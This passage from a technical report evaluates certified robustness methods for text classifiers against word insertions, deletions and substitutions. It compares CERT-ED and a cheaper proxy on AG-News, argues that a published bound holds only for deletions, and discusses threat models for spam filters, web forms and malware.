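3. Choose the lowest threshold $\lambda$ that few uncertified texts exceed. If $m(\lambda)$ of them do, the condition is $(1+m(\lambda))/(n+1) \le \alpha q^r$, where $q$ is the deletion rate.
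4. For each new text, choose the label by a vote over 50 copies, then approve it if the confidence on one further copy exceeds $\lambda$.

That takes 51 model runs, compared with about 2,000 for ordinary smoothing. The factor $q^r$ makes the threshold stricter to allow for the attacker's edits.

The results for AG-News are below. The first three columns of percentages are published, and the last was calculated for this report. The percentages include texts that the classifier mislabels.

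| Edits | Certified by CERT-ED | Approved by the proxy | Approved without a certificate | Share of approvals without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 36% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% |

At one edit, the proxy keeps most of CERT-ED's coverage with a small fraction of the computation. At five edits, nearly three quarters of the texts it approves have no certificate. Some of those texts may still be safe, but the average guarantee would allow these approvals even if none were. A rule that approved a random 5% of texts would satisfy the same guarantee at any radius, and at five edits the proxy approves less than 5%.

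The risk can also vary by class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, about 6% of approvals lacked a certificate at one of the tested radii, but the figure was 12% for cats and deer.

#### Insertions or deletions?

Zargarbashi and colleagues present the text results as protection against $r$ inserted words, but the bound they use is the right one for deleted words (own calculation). They took the bound from CERT-ED but read its count of deleted words as a count of inserted words.

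Suppose, for example, that a proxy approves every copy that contains the word "new" and no others. If the original text lacks the word, its approval rate is 0. If an attacker inserts "new", the word remains in one copy in ten at 90% deletion, so the approval rate rises to 10%. The published bound multiplies the original approval rate by $1/q^r$, which still gives 0, so the bound does not hold for this insertion.

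The published risks at r = 1, 2 and 3 edits match 5% × 0.9<sup>r</sup>, which suggests a deletion rate of 90%. At that rate, the correct formula limits wrong approvals to about 5.1% for one inserted word, 13% for three and 37% for five (own calculation). The 5% guarantee does hold against an attacker who only deletes words, so these results belong in the deletion row of a table of threat models.

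#### Using the proxy as a first filter

A system can also send the texts that the proxy rejects to the full certificate. If the full procedure takes 2,000 runs, as in the image experiments, an AG-News text would need about 620 runs on average at one edit and 1,910 at five (own calculation). At five edits, this saves few runs compared with using the full certificate on every text. The proxy's wrong approvals remain at either radius because the full certificate only checks the texts the proxy rejects.

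Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for auditing large datasets and for fast content pipelines, where some errors are tolerable. It suits spam filtering less well because the guarantee assumes that the original texts resemble the calibration texts, and a spammer writes the original as well as the edits. A spammer can also resubmit a message, since every submission gets fresh noise. A message with a 5% chance of approval on each attempt has about a 51% chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts (own calculation).

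### Who chooses the threat model

The system's operator is usually better placed to choose than the method's developer, because the operator knows which changes the system can reject and how much harm a wrong label does.

Substitution-only certificates are appropriate when the system can enforce the length of the input, such as a web form whose server rejects any submission without exactly twelve entries. Masking is probably also the better design here, because it preserves which field each entry came from, while deletion closes the gaps and loses that information. Requiring a Levenshtein certificate in this setting would mean accepting drawbacks to protect against inputs that never reach the classifier.

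Email has no such check. Huang and colleagues illustrate CERT-ED with a spam message that the Clare attack got past an unprotected classifier by inserting words. The altered message is two edits from the original, so it falls within CERT-ED's certified radius of 3, but no Hamming certificate covers it. A spam filter needs at least an insertion certificate, and in practice a Levenshtein one, because senders also misspell and replace words.

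A threat model for malware also needs to include insertions, and the edit budget matters as much as the allowed operations. A certificate for edits of up to 128 bytes gives no guarantee against an attack such as GAMMA, which adds about two megabytes.

Attackers have little reason to target classifiers for AG-News or IMDB, as Huang and colleagues concede. A comparison on such data has no operator to consult about the threat model, which is a good reason to publish results for several, so readers can find the row that matches their own system.

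The task also limits the edit budget. If inserting a single "not" can reverse the correct label, the operator might accept a smaller budget or a restricted vocabulary, even if an attacker would not respect either limit.

### One score or several

A single score helps someone who has to pick one method, and it makes selective reporting harder because authors can't quote only the rows of a table in which they lead. If the threat model is settled, the mean certified radius is a good candidate. It equals the sum of the certified accuracies at one edit, two edits and so on, with misclassified texts given a radius of zero, so it uses the whole certified accuracy curve. For CERT-ED on AG-News, it lies between 2.73 and 2.87 word edits, depending on how many texts reach the maximum radius of 6 (own calculation).

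A score that combines several threat models is harder to defend, because the ranking can depend on the weights chosen. For example, at four edits on AG-News, CERT-ED has a certified accuracy of 38.2% whether the attacker only substitutes words or mixes all three operations. RanMASK has 0% against mixed operations and, for this calculation, is assumed to have exactly 50% against substitutions alone. RanMASK then has the higher weighted average only if substitution-only attacks get more than 76% of the weight (own calculation).

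Such weights make sense for accidental errors, whose frequencies an operator can measure. A deliberate attacker chooses the operation after seeing the defence and has no reason to follow the weights. Against that attacker, the relevant score is the lowest among the operations the system allows, which is the substitution score for the web form and the Levenshtein score for the spam filter.
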